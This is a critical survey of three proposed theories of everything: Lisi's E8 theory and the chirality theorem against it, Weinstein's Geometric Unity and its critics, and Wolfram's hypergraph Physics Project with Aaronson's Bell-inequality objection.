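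The three known generations need more room than that. Each generation contains 15 left-handed fermions, counting antiparticles, so there are 45 in all. Each fermion takes up two dimensions because of its spin, and the right-handed fermions double the total, for 45 × 2 × 2 = 180. Lisi had given fermions 192 roots, because he included a type of neutrino that the Standard Model omits. At least 64 of those roots therefore had to be in the wrong part of E8.

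One generation needs 60 dimensions and two need 120, so counting dimensions alone does not exclude either. Distler and Garibaldi excluded both with a second argument, about chirality. Roughly speaking, a particle is right-handed if it spins like a right-handed screw moving forward, and left-handed if it spins the other way. The weak force acts on left-handed electrons but not on right-handed ones. A theory is chiral if its forces distinguish left from right in this way.

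A theory is nonchiral exactly when reversing every charge, under every force, leaves its full list of left-handed fermions, including antiparticles, unchanged. The list for the known particles does change, so they need a chiral theory. For example, the weak force acts on the left-handed electron but not on the left-handed positron, the electron's antiparticle. Electric charge alone would not show this difference, because the two particles have charges −1 and +1, and reversing both gives the same pair.

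Distler and Garibaldi asked whether E8 could meet three requirements together:

- The group for gravity and the group for the other forces both fit inside E8, and applying a change from one and then a change from the other gives the same result in either order.
- There are no particles with exotic high spins, which a consistent theory of this type cannot contain.
- The fermions are chiral.

They first listed every way to place gravity's group inside E8 without producing exotic spins, and found only six cases across all the versions of E8. For each case, they worked out the largest group that the other forces could form and how it acts on the left-handed fermions. Every time, reversing the charges left the list of these fermions unchanged. The same is therefore true for any smaller group inside the largest one, including the Standard Model's group, wherever it sits in E8.

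So E8 cannot hold even one generation without also holding a set of mirror fermions, whose right-handed forms feel the weak force. Nobody has seen such particles. Distler and Garibaldi add that there is no known way for a nonchiral theory to look chiral at low energies, and that there are strong arguments against one. The simplest way to hide a mirror fermion is to give it a large mass by pairing it with its ordinary partner, but this makes the partner heavy too, and ordinary electrons are light.

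### Lisi's reply

Lisi answered in *An Explicit Embedding of Gravity and the Standard Model in E8* (2010), where he wrote out, matrix by matrix, how gravity, the other forces and one generation of fermions fit into a version of E8. He accepted that this embedding includes mirror fermions. He argued that, since nobody can explain why fermions have the masses they do, mirror fermions might exist and be very heavy, and that it was "overly presumptuous" to declare the theory a failure. He also withdrew the direct assignment of the second and third generations, calling it "a vague hint towards some more mysterious structure".

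In a later article, *Garrett Lisi Responds to Criticism of his Proposed Unified Theory of Physics*, Lisi called the theorem a "straw man" that rests on unnecessary assumptions. This seems unfair, since the assumption that every root is assigned a particle came from his own 2007 paper. Both sides also agree that E8 has room for a generation with its mirror but not for a generation alone. Lisi's claim that one generation fits and Distler and Garibaldi's claim that it does not are therefore both correct in the sense each intends.

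Lisi's published reply gives up chirality, one of the three requirements. The theory then needs some unknown mechanism to make the mirror fermions heavy while leaving ordinary ones light. *Gravity and Unification* (2017), a review, grants that there is "some wiggle room", since nobody can exclude very heavy mirror fermions with certainty, but asks how the theory would then account for three generations. Distler and Garibaldi also report a private reply in which Lisi no longer regarded all 248 dimensions as particles. That avoids the chirality argument, but the count of 180 against 128 still applies.

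Both replies took away much of the theory's appeal. The 2007 version had a place for every known particle and needed twenty-odd new ones. Lisi's 2010 paper assigns at least 126 of the 248 dimensions to undiscovered particles, 64 of them to mirror fermions, and gives two of the three known generations no definite place. Lisi conceded that the theory is not much more than a speculative proposal until the problem of the generations is solved, though he still hoped to solve it with triality. *Lie Group Cosmology* (2015), which presents his successor theory, again uses triality to relate the three generations, but its particle assignments are "suggestive rather than definitive".

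Press coverage was slower to change. *String and M-theory* (2011), a defence of string theory against its critics, complains that one *Physics World* article had five web links to Lisi's side and none to Distler and Garibaldi's. *Scientific American* published an article by Lisi and James Weatherall in December 2010, after the theorem appeared. Schnitzer, Deser and Lawrence objected strongly in a letter to the editor, *Disagreeing on Everything*.

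The theorem settled the matter more clearly than an experiment could have. Lisi hoped the Large Hadron Collider would find some of the new particles, but in 2007 he said only that their masses were presumably large, so a failure to find them would have proved little. Any specialist could have checked the dimension count on the day the paper appeared. The theorem also covers every theory built in the same way.

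### Geometric Unity before it had a paper

Weinstein has a Harvard doctorate in mathematics. He had worked on his ideas privately since he was a student, while earning a living as an economist. In May 2013 the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy, who had known him since the 1990s, arranged for him to lecture at Oxford. Du Sautoy wrote in the *Guardian* that Weinstein's ideas offered "potential answers for many of the major problems in physics", according to the mathematics blog The Aperiodical.

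When Weinstein gave his lecture, physicists had no details to check. Peter Woit, a mathematician who had often enjoyed talking with him, wrote that day in *Eric Weinstein on Geometric Unity* that he had never seen them. The particle physicist Strassler wrote that fresh ideas from trained people are rare and welcome. He also gave what was probably the only reasonable verdict at the time, that nobody could know or even guess whether this idea was good without seeing it in detail.

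Geometric Unity starts from ordinary four-dimensional spacetime. At each point, ten numbers describe how to measure distances and times, and Weinstein treats these as ten further dimensions, for a total of 14. A single set of equations in this larger space is supposed to yield Einstein's equations for gravity and the equations for the other known forces and particles. As in Lisi's theory, one large group contains the symmetries of both spacetime and the other forces.

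In 2018 posts collected by The Portal Wiki, a site devoted to his work, Weinstein said that his theory has two true generations of fermions instead of three, with 16 particles in each instead of 15. He also said that chirality would be emergent, meaning that the basic equations treat left and right alike and the difference between left and right somehow arises from those equations. These claims are specific, but a reader could not derive them from anything he had published.

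### Nguyen and Polya's objections

Weinstein released a video of the lecture in April 2020. Timothy Nguyen, a machine-learning researcher at Google whose mathematics doctorate overlaps with the subject, then tried to reconstruct the theory with a co-author who used the pseudonym Theo Polya. Their *Response to Geometric Unity* appeared in February 2021. It cites 25 moments in Weinstein's videos, according to Decoding the Gurus, a podcast that interviewed Nguyen. Vice's *Eric Weinstein Says He Solved the Universe's Mysteries. Scientists Disagree* quotes their conclusion that the gaps they found "jeopardize Geometric Unity as a well-defined theory".

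The most basic gap concerns what Weinstein calls the Shiab operator. Einstein's equations use only part of the curvature of spacetime, and Weinstein needs an operator that similarly selects part of the curvature in his larger theory without breaking its symmetry. Nguyen and Polya argue that his definition treats two mathematical spaces as the same, though they match only if complex numbers replace real ones. The operator is not well defined without that change, but they say the change produces a symmetry group that does not allow a sensible quantum theory.

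Another objection is that Geometric Unity has a quantum anomaly, meaning that a symmetry of the original equations fails once quantum effects are included. If the forces depend on that symmetry, the theory becomes inconsistent. The Standard Model has no such anomaly because different particles' contributions cancel. One condition for this is that the electric charges in a generation add up to zero. The electron has −1, the neutrino 0, the up quark 2/3 in each of three colors and the down quark −1/3 in each of three colors, and −1 + 0 + 2 − 1 = 0. Nguyen and Polya found no such cancellation in Geometric Unity, and the straightforward ways to remove the anomaly would again leave the Shiab operator undefined.

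Nguyen and Polya also object to Geometric Unity's use of supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry that pairs fermions with force-carrying particles. In more than 11 dimensions, the usual form of supersymmetry requires particles with spins so high that physicists know of no ordinary consistent theory in which they interact. Geometric Unity has 14 dimensions, so Nguyen and Polya conclude that its proposed symmetry group cannot be right and that the theory is incomplete as stated.

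### Weinstein's answers

Weinstein released a draft paper on 1 April 2021. According to the theory's official page, *Geometric Unity*, he has chosen that date as a day for saying heretical things one truly believes. In the draft, he calls it a work of entertainment and forbids others to build on it without his permission, which is an odd condition for a theory that needs other people to pursue it.

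According to Decoding the Gurus, whose hosts are openly critical of Weinstein, he responded publicly to Nguyen and Polya mainly by accusing them of bad motives. A supporter, uncompetative, gives a more useful answer in *uncompetative reacts to Eric Weinstein's 2013 Geometric Unity*, saying that the critics wrongly assumed a chiral theory with the usual spacetime supersymmetry. This agrees with Weinstein's 2018 statement that chirality is emergent. If uncompetative is right, the objections about the anomaly and supersymmetry may not apply, but the objection about the operator remains.

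It would also leave Weinstein with a problem like Lisi's, since he would have to show how a nonchiral theory produces the chiral world physicists observe. Theories with extra dimensions have more ways of doing this than four-dimensional ones, so the idea is not hopeless, but he would need to work out a specific mechanism.

The exchanges of 2025 did little to settle any of this. In May, Weinstein debated Sean Carroll on *Piers Morgan Uncensored*, an online talk show. Carroll later told his podcast audience that the conversation was not productive and that they had no real reason to watch it. Decoding the Gurus' *Eric Weinstein vs. Sean Carroll* (2025) describes Weinstein as dwelling on personalities and on his claim that a single lecture in 1983 had led physics astray. In June, Weinstein discussed the theory for three hours with the interviewer Curt Jaimungal. Yet in October, *The big picture*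 (2025), by a sympathetic blogger trying to reconstruct the theory, still named the 2021 draft as the major source on it.

### What the delay cost

Specialists could check E8 theory from the day it appeared. Weinstein released a video of his Geometric Unity lecture almost seven years after giving it, and a draft of the theory almost eight years after. Even with the draft available, critics and supporters disagreed about what the theory assumes.

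Because Lisi shared his theory openly, it was publicly refuted, but he also learned within three years which parts to give up. Weinstein got much less useful criticism. He wrote in 2018 that he had been slow to return to the work because he found physicists' response to the lecture "bewildering", but they had been responding mostly to newspaper articles. The delay also weakens his claims to credit. He says he found the Seiberg–Witten equations, which transformed the study of four-dimensional spaces in the 1990s, before Nathan Seiberg and Edward Witten did. A dated paper would have made that claim easy to check.

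The delay gave critics more work and made their results less certain. Distler and Garibaldi could quote Lisi's table of particles and prove a theorem about it, but Nguyen and Polya had to guess definitions from a video, so a supporter can always reply that they guessed wrong. Nguyen was still publishing criticism in August 2025, more than four years after the pair's first response.

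## Wolfram's Physics Project and what has been derived from it

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist by training who founded the software company behind Mathematica, launched the Wolfram Physics Project in April 2020. Wolfram (2020), in *Finally We May Have a Path to the Fundamental Theory of Physics*, traces the idea to the early 1990s. The project's *Physics Project Publications* lists the launch documents as a 448-page description of the model by Wolfram and two technical papers by Jonathan Gorard, of 59 and 65 pages. These documents gave critics a written account of the theory, so they did not have to reconstruct it from a video.

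Wolfram proposes that one simple rule, applied repeatedly to a network of points, produces space, time and everything in them. In 2020 he had a framework in which every possible rule defines a specific model, but he did not have the rule that produces our universe. Most of the results since then concern the properties a rule would need for known physics to follow from it.

### Points, relations and rules

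The model starts with abstract points, which have no size or position, and relations between them. The relation {1,2} links point 1 to point 2 and can be drawn as an arrow. A relation may also link three or more points, which makes the network a hypergraph instead of an ordinary graph. In the model, space consists only of this network. It is supposed to look smooth on a large scale, as water does even though it is made of molecules.

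A law of physics is a rule for rewriting small pieces of the network. One of the project's standard examples is:

{{x,y},{y,z}} → {{w,y},{y,z},{z,w},{x,w}}

Wherever one relation ends at the point where another begins, this rule replaces both with four relations, including links to a new point, w. Suppose the universe starts as {{0,0},{0,0}}, a single point with two loops. Both relations run from 0 to 0, so x, y and z are all 0. If we call the new point 1, {w,y} becomes {1,0}, {y,z} becomes {0,0}, and {z,w} and {x,w} both become {0,1}. The result is {{1,0},{0,0},{0,1},{0,1}}.

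Time is the succession of such updates. At the next step, the rule can be applied in more than one way, and it does not determine which. It can act on {1,0} together with one copy of {0,1}, and also on {0,0} together with the other copy, which leaves eight relations. Or it can act on {1,0} together with {0,0}. The two copies of {0,1} then cannot be combined, because neither begins where the other ends, so this leaves six relations.

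### Causal graphs and multiway systems

Each update is called an event. A causal graph shows which events depend on which others, with an arrow from one event to another if the second uses a relation that the first produced. In the example above, every update in the second step uses relations from the first update, so an arrow runs from the first event to each of them. A multiway system follows every possible order of updates, as a branching graph of states.

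Strings of letters show more simply why the order matters. If AB may become A and BA may become B, the string ABA has two possible histories. Updating the first two letters gives AA, where neither rule applies. Updating the last two gives AB, which then becomes A. The two histories differ in both their final state and their number of events.

Now suppose the only rule is that AB may become BA, and the starting string is ABAB. Swapping the first pair gives BAAB, and swapping the last pair gives ABBA. Making the other swap then gives BABA in both cases, and swapping the middle pair gives BBAA. A system is confluent if diverging paths can always meet again like this. Both orders also give the same causal graph. The middle swap depends on both outer swaps, because it uses an A from the first pair and a B from the last, while the outer swaps don't depend on each other. A system is causally invariant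 if every order of updates eventually gives the same causal graph.

Gorard's launch paper treats confluence as necessary for causal invariance. But Piskunov, one of the project's developers, showed in *Confluence and Causal Invariance* (2020) that neither property implies the other. For example, a system that starts with a single A, which may become either B or C, is causally invariant but not confluent. Both possible histories contain one event, so their causal graphs match, but B and C never lead to a common state. Piskunov also pointed out that the project's software function for testing causal invariance actually tested for confluence.

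According to the Wolfram Physics Project's *A Class of Models with the Potential to Represent Fundamental Physics*, a rule is always causal invariant if its left-hand side contains only one relation. Otherwise, causal invariance can depend on the starting state. The project gives the example of a rule that turns AA into AAB, which is causal invariant starting from AABAA but not from AAA. In AAA, the two possible AA pairs share the middle letter, so updating one pair breaks up the other.

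### How a network can have a dimension

A network of abstract points has no built-in dimension, but you can work one out by counting points. Let N(r) be the number of points within r steps of a chosen point. If N(r) grows like rⁿ, the network has dimension n, so doubling r multiplies the count by about 2ⁿ. The table shows this for some regular networks.

| Network | Points within 10 steps | Points within 20 steps | Ratio |
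|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 21 | 41 | 1.95 |
| Square grid | 221 | 841 | 3.81 |
| Cubic grid | 1,561 | 11,521 | 7.38 |
| Tree with three links at each point | 3,070 | 3,145,726 | 1,025 |

The ratios for the line and the grids approach 2, 4 and 8 at larger distances, which correspond to one, two and three dimensions. The tree's ratio grows without limit, so the tree has no finite dimension and does not resemble ordinary space. Even a simple rule is useless as a model of the universe if it produces such a tree.

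Curvature adds a correction to the count. A circle of a given radius encloses slightly less area on a sphere than on a flat sheet, and similarly a positively curved network has fewer points within r steps than a flat one. *Some Relativistic and Gravitational Properties of the Wolfram Model* (Gorard, 2021), the current version of one of the launch papers, gives the count as N(r) = arⁿ(1 − Rr²/(6(n+2)) + …), where a is a constant and R is the curvature.

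He uses Ollivier–Ricci curvature to define curvature on a network without assuming a smooth space. In a simple version, we spread a unit of sand equally over the neighbours of one point, then move it so that it lies equally over the neighbours of an adjacent point. The curvature is 1 minus the shortest average distance the sand has to travel. In a triangle, half the sand can stay where it is and half moves one step, so the curvature is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. In a square grid, the average distance is 1 and the curvature is 0. In the tree from the table, the average distance is 5/3 and the curvature is −2/3.

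### From causal invariance to special relativity

In special relativity, observers moving relative to each other may disagree about which of two events happened first, but only if neither event could have influenced the other. Similarly, the two outer swaps in ABAB can happen in either order, but the middle swap always comes after both.

Gorard builds on this similarity by slicing the causal graph into successive moments, so that no event causes another in the same slice. Different ways of slicing correspond to different updating orders, and he interprets them as different observers' viewpoints. If the rule is causal invariant, these observers all agree about what caused what. Gorard calls this a discrete form of general covariance, the principle that the laws of physics do not depend on the choice of coordinates. Flat slices represent observers moving at steady speeds, and for them general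 covariance reduces to Lorentz covariance, the corresponding symmetry of special relativity. He illustrates this with the AB-to-BA rule on a long string, where tilting the slices to represent an observer moving at 5/13 of the speed of light changes the updating order but not the causes and effects.

This derivation assumes part of special relativity from the start. Gorard places the events on a grid and measures the separation between them as distance squared minus time squared, which is the formula from special relativity. He also sets the speed of light by definition, through the length of the links in the causal graph. Causal invariance ensures that observers agree about causes, but it does not by itself ensure that the events a given rule produces fit on such a grid.

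### From curvature to Einstein's equations

In general relativity, gravity is the curvature of spacetime, and Einstein's equations determine that curvature. Gorard's argument for recovering them has four main steps.

He first counts the events reachable from a given event within t steps in the causal graph. These events form a cone, and in flat spacetime of dimension n their number grows like tⁿ. Curvature again adds a correction, here proportional to the spacetime version of the Ollivier–Ricci curvature in the direction of the cone.

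Gorard then averages this correction over all directions and sums it over the whole causal graph. For the graph to keep a fixed dimension as it grows, the corrections must not keep building up. He expresses this as the condition that the total does not change when the metric, which gives the distances between nearby events, changes slightly.

He then replaces the sum with an integral in the limit of a very large graph. The integral has the same form as the Einstein–Hilbert action, a standard quantity in general relativity.

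The last step is a standard textbook derivation. If the Einstein–Hilbert action does not change when the metric changes slightly, the metric satisfies Einstein's equations for empty space.

Gorard includes matter by adding a term to the action. In his model, a particle would be a persistent tangle in the network, a piece that cannot be drawn on a flat sheet without crossing lines. If a rule never creates or removes such crossings on its own, a tangle can disappear only by meeting another tangle, a little like a particle meeting its antiparticle. But the general form of the matter term comes from ordinary relativity, and no rule in the paper produces an electron or any other known particle. The derivation also leaves the cosmological constant undetermined, because the same condition holds when any constant is added to the curvature sum.

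The argument depends on these assumptions:

- The rule is causal invariant.
- The causal graph can be sliced into successive moments that cover all of it and do not overlap, a condition called global hyperbolicity.
- The dimension settles at a fixed, finite value. Nothing in the argument makes that value four.
- The updates are weakly ergodic, meaning roughly that irregularities average out over the graph, so that an integral can replace the sum.
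- Terms from the boundary of spacetime are zero.
- A continuum limit exists, so that the causal graph looks more and more like a smooth spacetime as it grows.

In the second step, Gorard also assumes that a total that stops growing as the graph gets larger is equivalent to one that is unaffected by small changes in the metric. The paper does not prove this equivalence, and it is not obvious.

Gorard compares the argument to deriving the equations of fluid flow from colliding molecules. Many kinds of molecule lead to the same fluid equations, and likewise many rules might lead to Einstein's equations. This makes it more plausible that some rule does, but it also means that recovering the equations would do little to identify the right one. Einstein published his equations in 1915, so deriving them accommodates a known result rather than making a novel prediction.

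The paper also sketches an alternative to cosmic inflation, the rapid early expansion that most cosmologists use to explain why the universe looks so uniform. If every point in the early network was linked to every other, the network would have had a practically infinite dimension, which later fell to three, and signals could have crossed the universe almost at once. For the calculation, however, Gorard borrows an existing theory in which light was once much faster, and he assumes the drop in its speed rather than deriving it.

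### Is there a rule that meets the conditions?

Gorard says there is. Gorard (2021), in *Hypergraph Discretization of the Cauchy Problem in General Relativity*, reports simulations with a rule that "provably satisfies the Einstein field equations in the continuum limit". Gorard (2023), in *Non-Vacuum Solutions, Gravitational Collapse and Discrete Singularity Theorems in Wolfram Model Systems*, makes a similar claim, refers to earlier papers for the way to construct such rules, and prints the one it uses:

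{{x,y},{y,z},{z,w},{w,v}} → {{y,u},{u,v},{w,x},{x,u}}

This rule removes four relations and adds four, so it cannot grow a large universe from a small one. A simulation has to start with as many relations as it will ever have.

The printed rule is also not causal invariant from every starting state. One counterexample starts with five relations in a row, {{1,2},{2,3},{3,4},{4,5},{5,6}}. If the rule acts on the first four, the result is {{2,7},{7,5},{4,1},{1,7},{5,6}}. This still contains a chain of four relations, from 4 to 1 to 7 to 5 to 6, so the rule applies a second time and leaves no chain of four. If the rule acts on the last four instead, the result is {{1,2},{3,7},{7,6},{5,2},{2,7}}, which has no chain longer than three, so updating stops. The number of events therefore depends on the update order, with two in the first case and one in the second. The rule may still be causal invariant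 from the much larger networks in Gorard's simulations, but that would need its own proof.

Such proofs are not routine. At the project's 2021 summer school, Grossberndt outlined a program for proving causal invariance automatically, but described the method as still needing verification (*Towards Proving Causal Invariance in the Wolfram Model*, 2021). In 2024 another summer-school student was searching for rules that preserve geometric structure, according to the project's publication list. At best, then, Gorard has one rule that keeps an existing spacetime close to Einstein's equations. None of these papers gives a rule that produces a universe like ours from a simple start.

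### The simulated black holes

Gorard's 2021 simulations come in two versions. One uses a hypergraph as the grid for solving Einstein's equations, in a form that astrophysicists already use to simulate black holes. It handles single black holes and head-on collisions well. In a collision of two rotating black holes, the average error fell about 17-fold each time the number of points doubled, from 100 up to 1,600. This shows that a hypergraph makes a workable grid for known equations, but it isn't evidence that space is a hypergraph, because Gorard built Einstein's equations into the simulation.

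The other version, which Gorard calls pure Wolfram model evolution, uses only a rewriting rule to move the network forward in time. In the 2023 paper, this version simulates a ball of matter collapsing into a black hole. As the number of points rose from 100 to 1,600, the results approached the known solution of Einstein's equations, and the error fell from 0.15 to about 0.001, or roughly 3.4-fold with each doubling of the points. This is better evidence for the model because the program does not solve Einstein's equations to get from one moment to the next.

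However, a good deal of known physics goes into it. Gorard makes the starting network by scattering points at random over a curved space taken from general relativity. He chooses which updates to apply using conditions from standard black hole simulations. The matter is a simple field that obeys a discrete version of a known equation, with formulas physicists had already worked out for another theory of discrete spacetime. Gorard describes the techniques as "exceedingly limited in scope" because they depend on a very symmetrical collapse and idealized matter.

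### Links to causal sets and other rewriting research

That other theory is causal set theory, which predates the project by decades and has its own researchers. It treats spacetime as a large set of events and specifies only which events can influence which others. Physicists often produce causal sets by sprinkling points at random into a known spacetime. Luca Bombelli, Joe Henson and Rafael Sorkin proved that such a sprinkling into flat spacetime, unlike a regular grid, picks out no preferred state of motion.

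In *Algorithmic Causal Sets and the Wolfram Model* (2020), Gorard points out that a causal graph from a rewriting rule can also define a causal set. A rule could therefore give causal set theory a definite procedure for generating spacetime step by step. He argues that causal invariance is compatible with the reasoning of Bombelli and colleagues, but this does not prove that any rule generates a network as free of preferred directions as a random sprinkling.

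Gorard and Julia Dannemann-Freitag later adopted causal set methods for describing quantum fields in *Axiomatic Quantum Field Theory in Discrete Spacetime via Multiway Causal Structure* (2023). The fully relativistic version of their approach again needs a causally invariant rule.

Other computer scientists also study rewriting as a model of spacetime, but with different aims. Arrighi, Costes and Maignan (2025), in *Space-time reversible graph rewriting*, ask when a rewriting process can run backwards. They require only that any two nearby snapshots of the network determine each other, since updates can happen in different orders, and they find local conditions on a rule that guarantee this. One of their examples shows time dilation, the slowing of clocks that relativity predicts. Their theorems concern the rules themselves and do not depend on a large network resembling a smooth spacetime.

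### The proposed route to quantum mechanics

The project's account of quantum mechanics relies on the multiway system. Before a measurement, a quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several possible states. In the example that starts with ABA, one update can produce either AA or AB, and the project would treat these as parts of a superposition. *Pregeometric Spaces from Wolfram Model Rewriting Systems as Homotopy Types* (2021), by Xerxes Arsiwalla and Gorard, represents such superpositions with branchial graphs, which link states on different branches that have a recent common ancestor, as AA and AB do.

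Wolfram's earlier version followed a single history, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had argued that it could not reproduce quantum correlations. The current model follows every branch instead. When branches merge, several possible histories lead to the same state, and Wolfram suggests that causal invariance may in this way explain why observers agree on a single reality. But Piskunov's counterexample shows that causal invariance does not guarantee that branches merge, so merging has to be a separate assumption.

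Branching alone does not reproduce quantum mechanics. In quantum theory, each alternative has an amplitude, a number that may be negative or complex, so the amplitudes of two routes to the same outcome can cancel. This cancellation produces the dark bands seen when light passes through two slits. The number of paths to a state in a multiway system is never negative, so counting paths cannot produce cancellation. The project therefore needs a further rule to assign amplitudes to the paths.

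Some of the quantum work starts from known quantum theory instead of trying to derive it. In 2020 and 2021, Gorard, Manojna Namuduri and Arsiwalla applied multiway rewriting to the ZX-calculus, a system of diagrams for quantum circuits. The diagrams' rewriting rules already encode ordinary quantum mechanics, so the result is a method for simplifying circuits that can be useful whether or not the universe is a hypergraph. *Quantum Gates from Wolfram Model Multiway Rewriting Systems* (2025) uses multiway systems to build quantum gates, the basic operations of a quantum computer. This shows that multiway systems can represent known quantum operations. A derivation of quantum mechanics would also have to explain why nature follows those operations and not others that multiway systems can also represent.

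### The ruliad

The project began as a search for the rule of our universe, but in 2021 Wolfram moved towards the view that every possible rule applies. *The Wolfram Physics Project* (Wolfram, 2021) describes a "rulial space" of all possible rules, in which an observer occupies a kind of reference frame. Later that year he gave the name "ruliad" to the result of following all possible computational rules in all possible ways. The ruliad therefore contains every universe that any such rule could generate.

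This removes the question of why the universe should follow one particular rule. On this view, two observers could describe the same ruliad by different rules. In later essays, including one on "observer theory" in 2023, Wolfram therefore considers what observers with limited computing power would perceive.

The ruliad contains any rules that lead to Einstein's equations, along with rules that produce endless trees or nothing at all. It therefore implies no particular physics until someone specifies what observers are like and shows that they would see three dimensions of space and the known particles.

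## Objections to Wolfram's project and the response of physicists

Wolfram first proposed a network as the basis of physics in *A New Kind of Science*, a book of about 1,200 pages that his own company published in 2002. In *Book Review on A New Kind of Science* (Aaronson, 2002), Scott Aaronson, then a graduate student in computer science at Berkeley, called the book an impressive popularization of the fact that simple programs can behave in complicated ways. But he found that much of its physics repeated earlier research. Fotini Markopoulou and Lee Smolin had already described causal networks that arise from rules for updating graphs, and others had treated particles as defects in a network or calculated a network's dimension from its connections.

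The book has no bibliography, and its 349 pages of notes generally dismiss earlier work as misguided or irrelevant. Wolfram wrote that he had often used technical formalism to work out his physics, but he left it out of the book. Aaronson asked what Wolfram could lose by including it in the notes if it would make the ideas clearer.

The main novelty Aaronson could find in Wolfram's model was that its network was classical. The rules always acted on one definite network, and quantum mechanics was supposed to emerge as an approximation. Aaronson argued that no model of this kind can have causal invariance, obey relativity and match quantum experiments.

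### The two-player game

The argument uses a game for two players, Alice and Bob, who cannot communicate once it starts. A referee sends each of them a random bit, 0 or 1, and each replies with a bit. If both receive 1, they win by giving different replies. Otherwise they win by giving the same reply.

Without quantum effects, the two players cannot win more than 75 percent of the time on average. Suppose they agree in advance how each will reply to a 0 and to a 1. To win whenever at least one of them receives a 0, they must make all four planned replies the same. But then they also give the same reply when both receive a 1, and lose. Shared random numbers only let them switch between plans, and no plan wins in more than three of the four cases. They can reach the limit by always replying 0.

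Players who share a pair of entangled particles can do better. Measurements on such particles give correlated results, however far apart the particles are. In the protocol Aaronson describes, each player measures one particle and replies with the result. A player who receives 0 uses a standard setting, while one who receives 1 turns the setting by 22.5 degrees, Alice in one direction and Bob in the other. The chance that the results agree is cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the two settings.

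| Alice receives | Bob receives | Angle between settings | Replies needed to win | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0° | Same | 100% |
| 0 | 1 | 22.5° | Same | 85.4% |
| 1 | 0 | 22.5° | Same | 85.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 45° | Different | 50% |

The average is (5 + √2)/8, or about 80.2 percent. Better angles raise it to 85.4 percent, the most that quantum mechanics allows. In 1964 the physicist John Bell discovered the first limit on the correlations that local hidden-variable theories allow, and physicists call a result that beats such a limit a Bell violation. Experiments have produced Bell violations many times, so any theory of all physics has to allow them.

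### Why a hidden connection is not enough

Wolfram knew about these results. He suggested that when two particles collide, long threads may form between them in the network and remain when the particles separate. The threads bypass ordinary space, so they could carry information about Alice's measurement to Bob's particle.

Aaronson objects that relativity and causal invariance together make the threads useless. If Alice and Bob are far apart and measure at nearly the same time, some observers see Alice finish before Bob starts, and others see the reverse. In Wolfram's model, these viewpoints correspond to different updating orders. If Alice's updates come first, her reply can't depend on Bob's question, because no update has yet touched that part of the network. If Bob's come first, his reply can't depend on Alice's question. But a causal invariant rule gives the same replies in both orders,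 so neither reply can ever depend on the other player's question. The players can therefore do no better than a plan fixed in advance, which wins at most 75 percent of the time.

A random rule does no better if it still acts on one definite network, because the random numbers only choose among such plans. Aaronson concluded that a model has to give up at least one of four things:

- causal invariance
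- relativity
- Bell violations
- the assumption that the rule always acts on one definite network, not on a distribution or superposition of networks.

Current physics, in his view, gives up the last.

Todd Rowland, who worked for Wolfram, replied that a single update might cover both ends of a thread. Alice's and Bob's measurements would then be one event, so neither could come first, and Aaronson's argument would fail. Aaronson answered that this conflicts with relativity, because observers in relative motion disagree about whether distant events are simultaneous. If the two measurements are one event, some observers would see it happen at one time and others at two. The first group would have a privileged viewpoint, which relativity does not allow. Aaronson made this point more tentatively than his main argument, but it seems right.

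### Does the 2020 model escape?

Aaronson's argument does not apply directly to the 2020 model, which follows every branch instead of assuming one definite network. Alice may reply 0 on one branch and 1 on another, so there is no single pair of replies that every updating order must produce. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics avoids Bell's limit in much the same way. *Quantum Mechanics* (Gorard 2020) treats the simplest form of that interpretation as a multiway system whose branches never merge.

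Gorard (2020) gives his own, different explanation in *How can your models be consistent with Bell's theorem?* He describes the model as deterministic but explicitly nonlocal, because an event on one branch can influence an event on another even if they are far apart in space. He compares this to the de Broglie–Bohm theory, in which a wave guides particles that always have definite positions. The comparison doesn't remove the difficulty with relativity, because the usual versions of de Broglie–Bohm theory need a preferred state of motion, though no experiment can detect it. Aaronson's argument had also already allowed for nonlocal connections.

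Gorard's account of quantum mechanics also gives up the causal invariance that his derivation of relativity needs. His paper *Some Quantum Mechanical Properties of the Wolfram Model* studies rules in which causal invariance is "explicitly violated". Observers then restore it in effect through Knuth–Bendix completion, which adds rules so that diverging branches can meet. In the earlier example that starts with ABA, one history ends at AA and the other at A, and completion could add the rule that AA may become A. Gorard regards completion as the counterpart of a quantum measurement, which leaves one definite result out of several possibilities.

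Causal invariance then depends on the rules that observers add and is no longer a property of the underlying rule. If two observers are moving relative to each other, the rules they add must still lead them to agree on the results. A causally invariant underlying rule would guarantee their agreement, but without one, their agreement needs a separate proof.

A Bell violation alone is not enough, because with unrestricted links between branches, Alice and Bob could win every time. A complete account would also have to limit their win rate to 85.4 percent and prevent them from sending each other messages faster than light. Gorard says he has proved that a large multiway graph approaches the geometry of the space of quantum states. That result would bring the model much closer to deriving the 85.4 percent limit, if the model also gives the standard probabilities for measurements.

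The project's more recent work does not yet derive those probabilities from a rule. *Quantum Gates from Wolfram Model Multiway Rewriting Systems* represents quantum operations by giving each link in a multiway graph a weight. The paper chooses weights that satisfy unitarity, which keeps the probabilities of all outcomes adding up to 1, and acknowledges that other weights would violate unitarity. It also notes that the same pattern of links can represent either a gate that flips one bit depending on another or a gate that does nothing, so the graph alone does not determine what happens in a quantum system.

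### The reception in 2020

Wolfram reported receiving thousands of messages in the two weeks after the launch, including offers of help from physicists and mathematicians. A month after the launch, Scientific American published *Physicists Criticize Stephen Wolfram's 'Theory of Everything'*, in which the journalist Adam Becker collected several objections from other physicists.

Aaronson told Becker that the approach was "infinitely flexible", because its supporters could attach any accepted piece of physics to it. Gorard partly agreed. "We're just kind of fitting things," he said, but the purpose was to search systematically for rules that match our universe. Fitting is a reasonable way to narrow a search, but it provides little evidence until the search finds something. In the Wolfram Physics Project's *General* (2020), Wolfram listed finding specific rules among the remaining tasks. According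 to the project's publication list, students were looking in 2021 for rules that produce particle behaviour and in 2025 for ways to obtain well-defined geometries. The list, which runs to 2025, includes no announcement of a rule for our universe.

Daniel Harlow, a physicist at MIT, objected that experiments have confirmed existing theories to as much as one part in 10 billion, while Wolfram's successes were "at best, qualitative". Wolfram replied that his model reproduces relativity and the core of quantum mechanics, and that the precise predictions come from those theories. This is a fair answer for general relativity, since any model that leads to Einstein's equations makes the same predictions. It does not work for the most precise tests of quantum theory, such as those of the electron's magnetism. Predicting the results of those tests requires a theory that contains electrons and gives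 the strength of the electromagnetic force, and Wolfram's model does neither.

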